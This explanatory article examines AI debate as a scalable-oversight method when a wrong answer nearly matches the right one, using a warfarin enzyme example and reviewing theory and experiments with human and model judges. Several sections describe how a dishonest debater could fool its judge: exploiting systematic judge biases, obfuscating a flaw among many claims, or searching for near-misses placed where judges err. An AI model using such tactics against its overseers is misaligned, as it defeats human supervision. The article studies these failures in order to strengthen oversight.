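# AI debate when the wrong answer is close to the right one

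## The debate protocol and the near-miss answer

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who could not reliably settle the question alone reads the argument and picks a side. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. These methods are needed because developers train current models using human raters, who compare or score outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. When the raters can no longer tell good output from bad, training rewards whatever looks right to them.

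In science, a wrong answer can name the right drug, vitamin and chain of reactions but get a single enzyme wrong. Researchers have studied whether debate works at all more than the narrower question of whether a judge can still find the correct answer when the wrong one is this close.

### One debate from start to finish

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, which guarantees that one debater defends a wrong answer.

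Suppose the question is "How does the drug warfarin reduce clotting?" The experimenter tells one debater, Alice, to argue that warfarin blocks the enzyme that recycles vitamin K, and the other, Bob, to argue that it blocks the enzyme that uses vitamin K to activate clotting factors. Alice has the correct answer, but the judge does not know this.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), language models play all the roles, and a debate lasts three rounds by default, with a limit of 150 words per turn. A debater first reasons in private, then writes the argument that the judge will see. Alice and Bob both write from the transcript of earlier rounds, and if turns are sequential rather than simultaneous, Bob also reads what Alice has just written. In the first round, each would lay out a mechanism. In the second, Bob might point out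 that patients on warfarin have under-activated clotting factors, and Alice might reply that her answer predicts the same thing. The third round is their last chance to make an argument that distinguishes the two answers. The judge then reads the whole transcript and picks an answer. Judge accuracy, the main measure in this literature, is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer.

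During training, the verdict also serves as the reward, so the model becomes more likely to produce winning arguments. Because it plays both sides against copies of itself, its opponent improves too. A judge who tends to fall for Bob's kind of answer therefore does more damage than one wrong verdict, since each such verdict trains the model to argue that way again. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty will end up as the winning strategy, based on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To save human time, they suggest that a second model, trained to predict the human verdict, could judge most of the debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. Kenton and colleagues did no training of this sort. They prompted existing models to play the roles and measured judge accuracy, which they describe as a proxy.

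Experimenters can compare debate with consultancy or direct answering. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They concede that this makes consultancy a fairly weak baseline. Direct answering, where the judge gets no help from debaters, is a harder baseline, because a protocol that cannot beat it hasn't helped the judge.

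Besides accuracy, some experiments report a false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. When the judge must choose between one right and one wrong answer, either measure can be calculated from the other, because every error means accepting a wrong answer. In consultancy, accuracy alone doesn't determine the false positive rate. If half the consultants are wrong and the judge believes all of them, accuracy is 50% and the false positive rate is 100%.

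Many experiments also include an information asymmetry, in which the debaters can read a story or article that the judge cannot. The debaters quote from it, and software checks that each quotation occurs in the text. This check matters because the judge needs some evidence that neither side can fake. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. But a genuine quotation can still mislead, as one does in the warfarin case.

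### Warfarin and the wrong enzyme

Bob's answer is a near-miss, a wrong answer that shares most of the correct answer's content and support but differs in one decisive element.

The liver makes clotting factors II, VII, IX and X in an inactive form. An enzyme called the carboxylase activates them by modifying particular glutamate units so that the proteins can bind calcium. This reaction needs reduced vitamin K and converts it into vitamin K epoxide. Another enzyme, vitamin K epoxide reductase (VKORC1), turns the epoxide back into reduced vitamin K in two steps, with a quinone as the intermediate. Warfarin inhibits the reductase (Berkner and Runge, 2022, *Vitamin K-Dependent Protein Activation*). Reduced vitamin K then runs short, and the liver releases clotting factors that are only partly activated.

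In the near-miss answer, warfarin acts on the carboxylase instead of vitamin K epoxide reductase. The vitamin, the cycle, the clotting factors and the bleeding risk are the same as in the correct answer. Napolitano, Mariani and Lapecorella (2010) report in *Hereditary combined deficiency of the vitamin K-dependent clotting factors* that inherited defects in either enzyme leave the clotting factors under-activated, with a comparable loss of function. Measuring the clotting factors therefore will not show which enzyme has failed.

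The delay before warfarin takes full effect doesn't show which enzyme it blocks either. Patients starting warfarin need another anticoagulant, heparin, alongside it for several days, and the review *Anticoagulants beyond coagulation* (2026) attributes this to the long half-lives of factors II and X. Factors that the liver activated before the first dose keep circulating, whichever enzyme the drug blocks.

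The judge needs discriminating evidence, which is more probable if one answer is true than if the other is. This evidence must bear on the decisive difference, the claim on which the correct answer and the near-miss disagree. Here, that claim is which enzyme is blocked.

| Finding | If warfarin blocks the recycling enzyme | If warfarin blocks the carboxylase |
|---|---|---|
| Under-activated clotting factors | Expected | Expected |
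| Full effect only after days | Expected | Expected |
| Extra vitamin K restores clotting | Expected | Possible |
| Vitamin K epoxide | Builds up | Falls, because less of it forms |
| Mutations in the recycling enzyme cause resistance to warfarin | Expected | Hard to explain |

The epoxide row separates the answers most clearly, because epoxide should rise under one and fall under the other. If recycling is blocked, the carboxylase keeps producing epoxide for as long as its supply lasts, and little of it gets converted back. Hardly any epoxide forms if the carboxylase itself is blocked. These predictions are inferred from the layout of the cycle, not measured in patients. Berkner and Runge note that warfarin suppresses the second recycling step, from quinone to reduced vitamin K, much more strongly than the first, from epoxide to quinone. Some epoxide therefore still gets cleared, so it should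 build up less than under a complete block, but it should still rise.

Alice can also argue from resistance mutations. Czogalla, Watzka and Oldenburg (2015), in *Structural Modeling Insights into Human VKORC1 Phenotypes*, count 28 human mutations in the recycling enzyme that make patients need larger doses of warfarin or related drugs. Bob could reply that the altered enzyme may recycle faster and keep a half-blocked carboxylase supplied, but the laboratory data that Czogalla and colleagues collect are evidence against this. In cultured cells carrying one of these mutations, for instance, halving the enzyme's activity took about 50 times the usual concentration of warfarin, as one would expect if the drug acts on that enzyme.

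In the vitamin K row, Alice might present the fact that extra vitamin K reverses warfarin as proof that recycling was the problem. But Napolitano and colleagues give vitamin K as the mainstay of treatment for both inherited forms, including the one caused by a faulty carboxylase. An honest debater who relies on this point is supporting a true conclusion with weak evidence, and a good opponent will exploit that.

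A little probability shows why the shared findings should not move the judge. For evidence E, the odds between answers A and B update as

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B).

The under-activated factors and the delay are about equally probable whichever answer is right, so each multiplies the odds by roughly one. A judge who started at even odds should still be at about even odds after hearing both, however long the debaters spend on them. Suppose, for illustration, that the epoxide finding is ten times as probable if Alice's answer is right as if Bob's is. That finding alone would raise the judge's probability for Alice's answer from 50% to about 91%, so Bob's best plan is to talk about everything else.

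Bob's answer also sounds more direct. The carboxylase activates clotting factors, so "warfarin blocks activation" links the drug to its effect in one step. Alice has to explain that warfarin blocks recycling, and that the resulting shortage of active vitamin K leaves the carboxylase with too little to work on. Medical shorthand makes her task harder. *Anticoagulants, Their Laboratory Monitoring, and Reversal*, a 2026 review, describes these drugs as working "by inhibiting the hepatic gamma carboxylation" of clotting factors, and names the enzyme they bind, the recycling enzyme, only later in the same sentence. The sentence is correct, but Bob could quote its first half, pass a quotation check and leave the judge with the wrong enzyme. *Warfarin-Induced Developmental Toxicity*, another 2026 review, describes the order of events in a way that is harder to misread. Warfarin inhibits the recycling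 enzyme, active vitamin K runs down, and clotting factor activation is reduced as a result.

A debater defending the wrong answer could also divert the debate to a real scientific dispute. Both of those 2026 reviews describe warfarin as competing for a place on the enzyme, while Berkner and Runge cite studies that found the inhibition to be noncompetitive and irreversible. Two debaters could spend a whole round on this without addressing which enzyme warfarin inhibits.

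### Other ways to be nearly right

The carboxylase answer has the right process but the wrong step. There are at least three other kinds of near-miss, and the same pharmacology has an example of each.

- Right cause, wrong direction. Asked what happens to vitamin K epoxide when warfarin blocks recycling, a debater says that it falls. The drug, the enzyme and the molecule are all correct.
- Right finding, wrong scope. "Mutations in the recycling enzyme cause warfarin resistance" holds for most known mutations. "All such mutations do" is false, since Czogalla and colleagues describe one that causes an inherited bleeding disorder instead.
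- A true statement that does not answer the question. "Warfarin leaves clotting factors under-activated" is correct, and it does not tell anyone how warfarin does this.

The honest debater has to counter each form differently. To refute a wrong step or a wrong direction, the debater needs a fact that the judge may lack. One counterexample may be enough to refute an overstretched scope. The true but unresponsive answer seems the most awkward to counter, because there is nothing in it to refute, so the honest debater has to bring the judge back to the wording of the question. Kenton and colleagues found something related in two of the 12 mistaken verdicts they read from one question set, where an inattentive judge had let the dishonest debater narrow attention to an incomplete part of the question.

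Closeness to the truth also differs from salience, which is how strongly an answer or argument draws attention or feels relevant, whether or not it is correct. Closeness is a relation between two answers, while salience also depends on what the judge has heard before and finds easy to picture. "Warfarin thins the blood" is salient to most people but far from the actual mechanism. A near-miss about an obscure intermediate step could be very close to the truth and appeal to nobody. The carboxylase answer is troublesome because it is both close and salient, so if a judge accepts it, we cannot tell from the verdict alone which property persuaded them.

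### Where the wrong answers in debate experiments come from

How much existing experiments can reveal about near-misses depends on their distractors, the wrong answers offered beside the correct one. Researchers mostly took these wrong answers from tests written by others for other purposes.

Much of the early work uses *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built from long passages, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. Twenty-two hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read full passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote ten questions on each, with four options per question. Five people then tried each question with 40 seconds to skim or search the passage. If most of them failed while readers with unlimited time got it right, the question counted as hard and its writer earned a bonus.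 This gave writers a direct incentive to produce wrong options that would fool a hurried reader. Always picking the option with the largest share of its words in the passage scores 26.6%, barely better than guessing, so matching words is not enough to rule out the wrong options.

That makes the distractors tempting, though not necessarily close to the right answer. One sample question asks for a character's greatest fear, and the options are four different fears: being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. Another question looks much more like a near-miss. Its correct option is that the author wants to make a point about what has the most impact on the economy, and a wrong one is that he wants to make a point about how many things affect the unemployment rate. The untimed readers also voted on which wrong option was the best distractor. These votes are the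 nearest thing in the dataset to a closeness label, but the readers agreed only weakly, and they were rating plausibility. Pang and colleagues also dropped any question that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which was sensible for a test but probably removed some of the closest pairs.

GPQA is closer to the scientific case. It consists of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote both the questions and the wrong options, and they meant the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. When David Rein and colleagues released it in 2023, experts in the relevant field answered about 65% correctly and skilled non-experts with web access about 34%, where guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, from September 2026, lists that model at 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a more strictly filtered subset, and every rival model in the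 same table above 92%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and each is the best score across effort settings. With a current frontier model as judge, a GPQA experiment would leave little room for the debaters to help, so the judge has to be a much weaker model or a person without training in the field.

Kenton and colleagues used both sets, along with six others. Where a test offered several options, they generally kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random (QuALITY already had two options per question from earlier debate work). If exactly one of three wrong options is a near-miss, a random pick keeps it a third of the time. They sampled 128 questions per task, so on that assumption about 43 would pair the correct answer with the near-miss. The judge's accuracy on those questions would have a standard error of around seven percentage points, and only a large near-miss effect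 would be visible in the overall average.

The wrong answers for two of the tasks came from a machine. For the school mathematics problems, a language model wrote 32 short programs per problem, and the experimenters paired one that produced the right number with one that did not. For a set of logic puzzles, they negated the statements in the correct chain of reasoning, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa.

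Nobody has graded the distractors in these sets for closeness, so deciding which sets contain near-misses is a matter of judgment. GPQA seems the most likely source of scientific ones, because a specialist who wants a wrong answer to fool a capable outsider with a search engine has good reason to make most of it right. The mathematics pairs probably include many programs that fail at one line, but a judge who can redo the calculation doesn't need a debate to catch them. The flipped logic chains are very close in wording, but a judge can settle them by reading the premises carefully, without outside evidence. The hard half of QuALITY probably contains a fair number of near-misses about motives and events in stories, where a debater can quote the decisive passage. In the warfarin case, the decisive evidence would instead be a laboratory measurement that the judge has to take on trust or find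 some way to check.

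## What theory predicts when two answers share most of their support

To know whether a judge can settle a dispute about one laboratory measurement, we need to know why lies should lose debates. Irving and colleagues give this reason: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard this as an empirical claim that may be true of some subjects and false of others. Where it is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing alone.

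The claim depends on the judge as much as on the debaters, because a refutation only works if the judge accepts it. In one example from the paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked Bali after the opening answers, without thinking about passports, and then switched to Alaska after Alice's objection. The debate therefore has to run until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and the judge must be able to assess the final statement. Irving and colleagues also want the judge to rule against a debater for a single refuted point, even if the debater's other points sounded convincing, though they admit that people may find this rule unintuitive.

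Irving and Askell (2019) also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They think that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they don't know whether people reach that level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits them with the related idea that debate usefully amplifies a judge only if the judge has a minimum level of capability. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) likewise points out that predicting that optimal debaters never lie requires both the 2018 hypothesis and a restriction on how the judge behaves.

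The claim covers all lies, whether they are wrong throughout or in a single place. There are reasonable arguments both that a near-miss should be easier to refute than other lies and that it should be harder.

### The case that closeness helps

When two answers have little in common, the debaters can disagree about almost anything, and the judge has to follow all of it. In the warfarin debate, the answers share most of their support, so Alice and Bob can concede the vitamin K cycle, the under-activated clotting factors and the bleeding risk in a sentence, then argue only about which enzyme the drug blocks. Under Kenton and colleagues' default limits, each debater has 450 words in total and can spend nearly all of them on the enzyme, instead of 45 words on each of ten disputed points. The judge also has to learn only one reaction rather than a whole pathway.

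Irving and colleagues describe a debate in which the size of a lie hardly affects how long it takes to expose. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some limit, and the judge has no way to count them. Suppose the limit is one million and she says 78,499, one too many. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, names that half. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 20 halvings, whether her total was off by one or by ten thousand, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

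Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge needs to read in debates like this. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the pointer, the claimed result and the two inputs. For a computation of m simple steps, this takes at most log₂ m + 3 bits, so a million steps need about 23. They also prove that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

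This result is encouraging for near-misses, because a judge who only has to check the disputed step loses nothing when all the other steps are the same. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge reads perfectly. It concerns how much the judge must look at, whereas a near-miss is dangerous mainly because the judge may look at the right step and still misjudge it.

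How likely that is depends on the kind of step the debate ends on. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about an advanced mathematical proof that narrows to one inference. Both sides accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They dispute only whether the free functor is therefore unique. A careful judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that it follows. The warfarin debate would end on the epoxide measurement, and the judge can't work out the result of that measurement by reading carefully.

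A judge can fail even when careful reading is enough. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. They traced the mistake directly to the judge's faulty logic in 11 of them. They also found that the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, as the hopeful case requires, but the judge did not make use of it. Kenton and colleagues chose these debates because the verdicts were wrong, so the transcripts don't show how often judges fail this way.

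### A simple model of a judge who leans the wrong way

Another example from Irving and colleagues suggests why near-misses might be harder to refute. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. Bob's lie can be refuted because it conflicts with the facts around it. A near-miss conflicts with far fewer facts, since most of the facts around the decisive difference are the same under both answers.

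*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses an ideal judge who calculates an expected answer from the evidence at the end of the debate. It leaves open whether debate fails gradually or abruptly as real judges depart from this ideal. The model below adds one such departure, a fixed bias towards the wrong answer. It is an illustration made for this question, and nobody has fitted it to data.

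Suppose that the judge starts at even odds and updates them as in the warfarin example, where each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, P(E | A) / P(E | B). Call this ratio r, with A as the correct answer and B as the near-miss. Using natural logarithms,

log-odds for the correct answer = log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log rₙ − s,

where s is a salience term for the wrong answer. The logistic function turns the log-odds into a probability:

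probability of picking the correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

To treat this probability as judge accuracy, the model has to assume that judges vary, so that the share who pick the correct answer rises smoothly with the log-odds. If every judge had exactly the same log-odds and always picked the likelier answer, accuracy would be either 100% or 0%.

Shared evidence has a ratio of 1, so it adds log 1 = 0 to the log odds. If the wrong answer differs from the correct one in many places, Alice might have five modest discriminating facts, each with a ratio of 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and accuracy is 88%. A salience term of 0.6 favouring the wrong answer divides the odds by about 1.8 and lowers accuracy to 81%. If Alice has only one such fact, accuracy is 60% without the salience term and 45% with it, so the same salience term now makes her lose more often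 than she wins.

| Alice's discriminating evidence | Accuracy with no salience term | Accuracy with a salience term of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five facts, each with ratio 1.5 | 88% | 81% |
| One fact with ratio 1.5 | 60% | 45% |
| One fact with ratio 10, which the judge can check | 91% | 85% |
| The same fact, if the judge half suspects that Alice made it up | 64% | 49% |

Once the salience term applies, Alice does slightly better with one strong fact that the judge can check than with the five modest ones. Her disadvantage therefore comes from a shortage of usable evidence, which closeness may cause but doesn't guarantee. The warfarin near-miss is very close to the right answer, but the epoxide measurement would separate the two well if the judge could see it.

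The last row shows how much the result depends on checking the fact. Suppose the fact holds with probability 90% if Alice's answer is right and 9% if Bob's is. The judge thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice would assert it regardless of whether it is true, and that otherwise she would assert it only if it is true. The probability that she asserts it is then 95% if she is right (half of 90%, plus 50%) and 54.5% if she is wrong. The ratio between the two cases falls from 10 (90% to 9%) to about 1.7, which is too little to overcome the salience term. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate. This is compatible with the prediction, although the sample was small and some cases were harder than others.

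The model multiplies likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given either answer. Five assays that use the same faulty reagent provide less evidence than five independent ones, so the 88% is too high for many real sets of facts. The model also assumes that the judge recognises shared evidence as shared. If Bob presents five shared facts and the judge mistakes each for slight support for his answer, with a likelihood ratio of 1.13, the combined effect is about as large as the salience term of 0.6. The judge would then seem biased towards Bob's answer even if the answer itself had no special appeal.

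Its biggest omission is the effect of the debate itself, since the ratios stay fixed. The hope is that 450 words on one fact would teach the judge to weigh that fact properly, perhaps raising a perceived ratio of 1.5 to something much higher, but Bob's replies could also lower it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* raises the possibility that a losing debater will complicate the argument on purpose to make the outcome more random. This would help Bob whenever the evidence favours Alice, because randomness moves her chances of winning towards 50%.

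The model also doesn't allow a third verdict, that the evidence does not settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If nobody has measured the one thing that separates two answers, the third verdict is the honest one, but an experiment that makes the judge choose between two options rules it out.

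### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

So far the honest debater has known where the other side went wrong. In the obfuscated arguments problem, the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. The opponent can run a fast test which shows that the number is not prime, so some interval must contain a factor. But to identify that interval, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no known method does that efficiently for numbers of this kind. The judge sees a list of plausible claims and an opponent who can only guess which is false.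 Such arguments also arose unplanned in Beth Barnes's debate experiments, published in 2020.

A near-miss can become an obfuscated argument when knowing where the answers differ doesn't reveal where the argument for the wrong one fails. For example, two debaters might defend values for a physical constant that differ by a factor of two, each with a derivation hundreds of lines long. The difference between the answers is obvious, but the faulty line could be anywhere. In the warfarin case, both debaters know that the answers differ over the enzyme, but Bob could still make the error hard to find by supporting the carboxylase with 30 claims about assays, doses and cell lines, one of them false.

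Prover-estimator debate removes the need for the opponent to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks the main claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. At the last level, a human judges whether the chosen claim is true. Throughout the debate, the prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, including inconsistencies between consecutive rounds.

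Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1 and the prover has little to gain. If the prover does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The estimator has defended against the argument without locating the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's payoff low on average this way. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, though the bound on the extra computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims per level.

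This protection makes honest provers vulnerable, because an estimator can attack a correct argument by slightly doubting every part of it. The guarantee that honest provers win therefore requires subclaims that the prover can answer, and a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion flips with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim flips with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier definition.) For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If a different quarter were wrong each time, every favourable study would have an error probability of 1/4 and the majority would flip every time, so ρ is 4.

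Under the paper's formal definition, an answer that depends on a single subclaim is stable. The conclusion flips exactly when that subclaim flips, so ρ is 1, the lowest value possible for any conclusion that can flip at all. One of the paper's informal summaries suggests otherwise, because it describes stability as not being sensitive to a small set of evidence. A conclusion is unstable when it depends on a long chain of subclaims that must all hold. With 20 true subclaims, an adversary can arrange the errors so that only one fails at a time. The conclusion then fails 20 times as often as any single subclaim, so ρ is 20.

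The correct answer's stability therefore depends on what the prover has to establish. If Alice must prove the whole account of warfarin, from the drug to the bleeding risk, her argument is fragile. If everyone grants the shared steps and she only has to show that the drug blocks one enzyme and not the other, the top of the argument is as stable as it can be. This matters for training because, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed before the verdicts give a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With two levels and ignoring constant factors, that is one debate for ρ = 1, 16 for ρ = 4 and 400 for ρ = 20. The protocol has no step for granting shared content, so someone would have to build the concession into the question.

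Stability also does not guarantee that the judge gets the last claim right. When ρ equals 1, the verdict depends on a single claim, and no other evidence can offset an error in judging it. If judges misread the epoxide result 30% of the time, up to 30% of verdicts could be wrong. The proofs avoid this problem by treating human judgment at the final step as the truth.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

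According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) dispute that last assumption. They argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and they use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems exploiting the biases of the people who judge them. They suggest juries as a partial remedy.

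Random errors are much less of a threat than systematic ones. A judge who has a 5% chance of misjudging any final claim still rewards honesty in 95% of debates. If the judge is instead always right about 95% of claims and always wrong about the other 5%, the average error rate is the same, but a debater can learn which claims the judge gets wrong and steer towards them. If a debate could end on any of 20 claims, and each independently has a 5% chance of being one the judge always gets wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is.

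By that arithmetic, closeness should help the honest side. A near-miss with only two disputed claims gives the dishonest debater about a 10% chance of finding one that the judge always gets wrong. But this assumes that someone else picked the wrong answer. In the original game, debaters choose their own answers, and a system trained to win could search for a near-miss whose single difference falls where the judge is unreliable. The rest of the answer would be true and need no defence. Experiments with assigned answers cannot detect this kind of search. Carro and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study, where debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results describe average performance rather than the worst case that Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial.

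A small image experiment by Irving and colleagues comes closer to testing it. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two software debaters saw the whole digit, committed to different labels and took turns revealing three pixels each. The experimenters let the liar try all nine wrong labels and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. After debates, it picked the honest label for 88.9% of the images, so debate helped a great deal even against the most effective wrong label.

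With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. In the debates, successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. These pairs look alike, but nobody scored the digits for similarity, so calling them near-misses is an interpretation. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this pattern. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, and the best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. If they are right, the honest debater had evidence that distinguished the two digits but could not show it to the judge.

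Carro and colleagues also suggest that one of their results could directly challenge the 2018 claim. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who held the right answer abandoned it more often than those who held the wrong answer corrected it. This is fairly weak evidence against debate, because the judges were discussing a verdict among themselves, the experimenters had assigned their beliefs, and the pattern reversed in mixed panels.

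### Measuring the advantage of truth

If debate is a training method, what matters is whether a debater earns more by defending the correct answer than by defending the wrong one. Judge accuracy measures this only indirectly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring it directly with the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

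The score is log p(true) − log p(false), where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI system argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that one instead. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive score means the system is more likely to convince the judge when it argues for the true answer.

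The case against using accuracy as the measure rests on a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks any answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it completely would be very accurate without supervising anything. The agent score difference for OpenTrust is zero, because the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

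When identical debaters argue simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is being scored, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The agent score difference is then the judge's log-odds for the correct answer, the same quantity as in the model above. With the salience term included, this difference is about 1.43 for five modest facts, −0.19 for one modest fact and 1.70 for one strong fact that the judge can check. The negative value would be worrying in training, because the system scores higher on those questions by defending the near-miss.

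An average score can hide this. Suppose that 90% of the questions in a test have distractors like the one in the five-fact case, and the other 10% have near-misses that differ from the right answer by a single modest fact. The average score would be about 1.27, which looks good, but training would still push the system towards the wrong answer on the near-misses. Researchers would have to report the score separately for close and distant distractors to reveal the problem. The score also relies on models that lie when instructed to, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues caution that such lies may not resemble those of a system that has learned to deceive.

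## Experiments with human judges

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who had read a QuALITY passage to write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, although extracts from the passage selected by a person did. A follow-up from the same year added a second turn, in which each side answered the other, and again found no gain in accuracy.

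Later researchers kept the stories and the hard questions, but ran longer debates in which the judge could not open the story at all.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, from New York University, reported the first positive result. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). In 91% of the debates, judges began with 45% to 55% confidence in either answer, so they had almost nothing to go on besides the debate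 itself. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

The wrong answer in each debate was the option that QuALITY's readers most often voted the best distractor, and some of these will be near-misses. But the experimenters dropped questions that a reader could settle from one or two sentences, because a single quotation might have ended the debate. This rule probably removed many near-misses that can be ruled out by checking one fact, which are the kind that debate should in theory handle best.

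*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question, again with the best distractor as the wrong answer. The debater, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy standing in for the judge chose the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit, so neither protocol could improve accuracy just by giving the judge more to read. Twenty-one people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

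People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. This baseline came from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain doesn't compare accuracy on the same questions. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gain, though, because Khan and colleagues ran several earlier rounds, each with new questions, and accuracy in debates where the judge only read the transcript stayed between 86% and 92%.

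GPT-4 had done worse as a debater in the New York experiment, where judges scored 78% with AI debate and 80% with AI consultancy. One likely reason is that it quoted so little, giving the judge about 127 characters of new quotation per round, against 362 from human debaters. In debates, 35% of what it quoted was repetition. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study seem to have needed quotations, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they mostly relied on them. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

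Khan and colleagues found the same reliance on quotations when language models judged. GPT-4-Turbo as judge was 76% accurate with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. It did better than with the full debate when it saw only the debaters' quotations, and worse when it saw only their arguments. Together with Parrish and colleagues' result about extracts, this suggests that much of the benefit of these debates comes from having two motivated readers search the text for evidence. When the wrong answer is close to the right one, the benefit would then depend on whether they find the passage that distinguishes the two.

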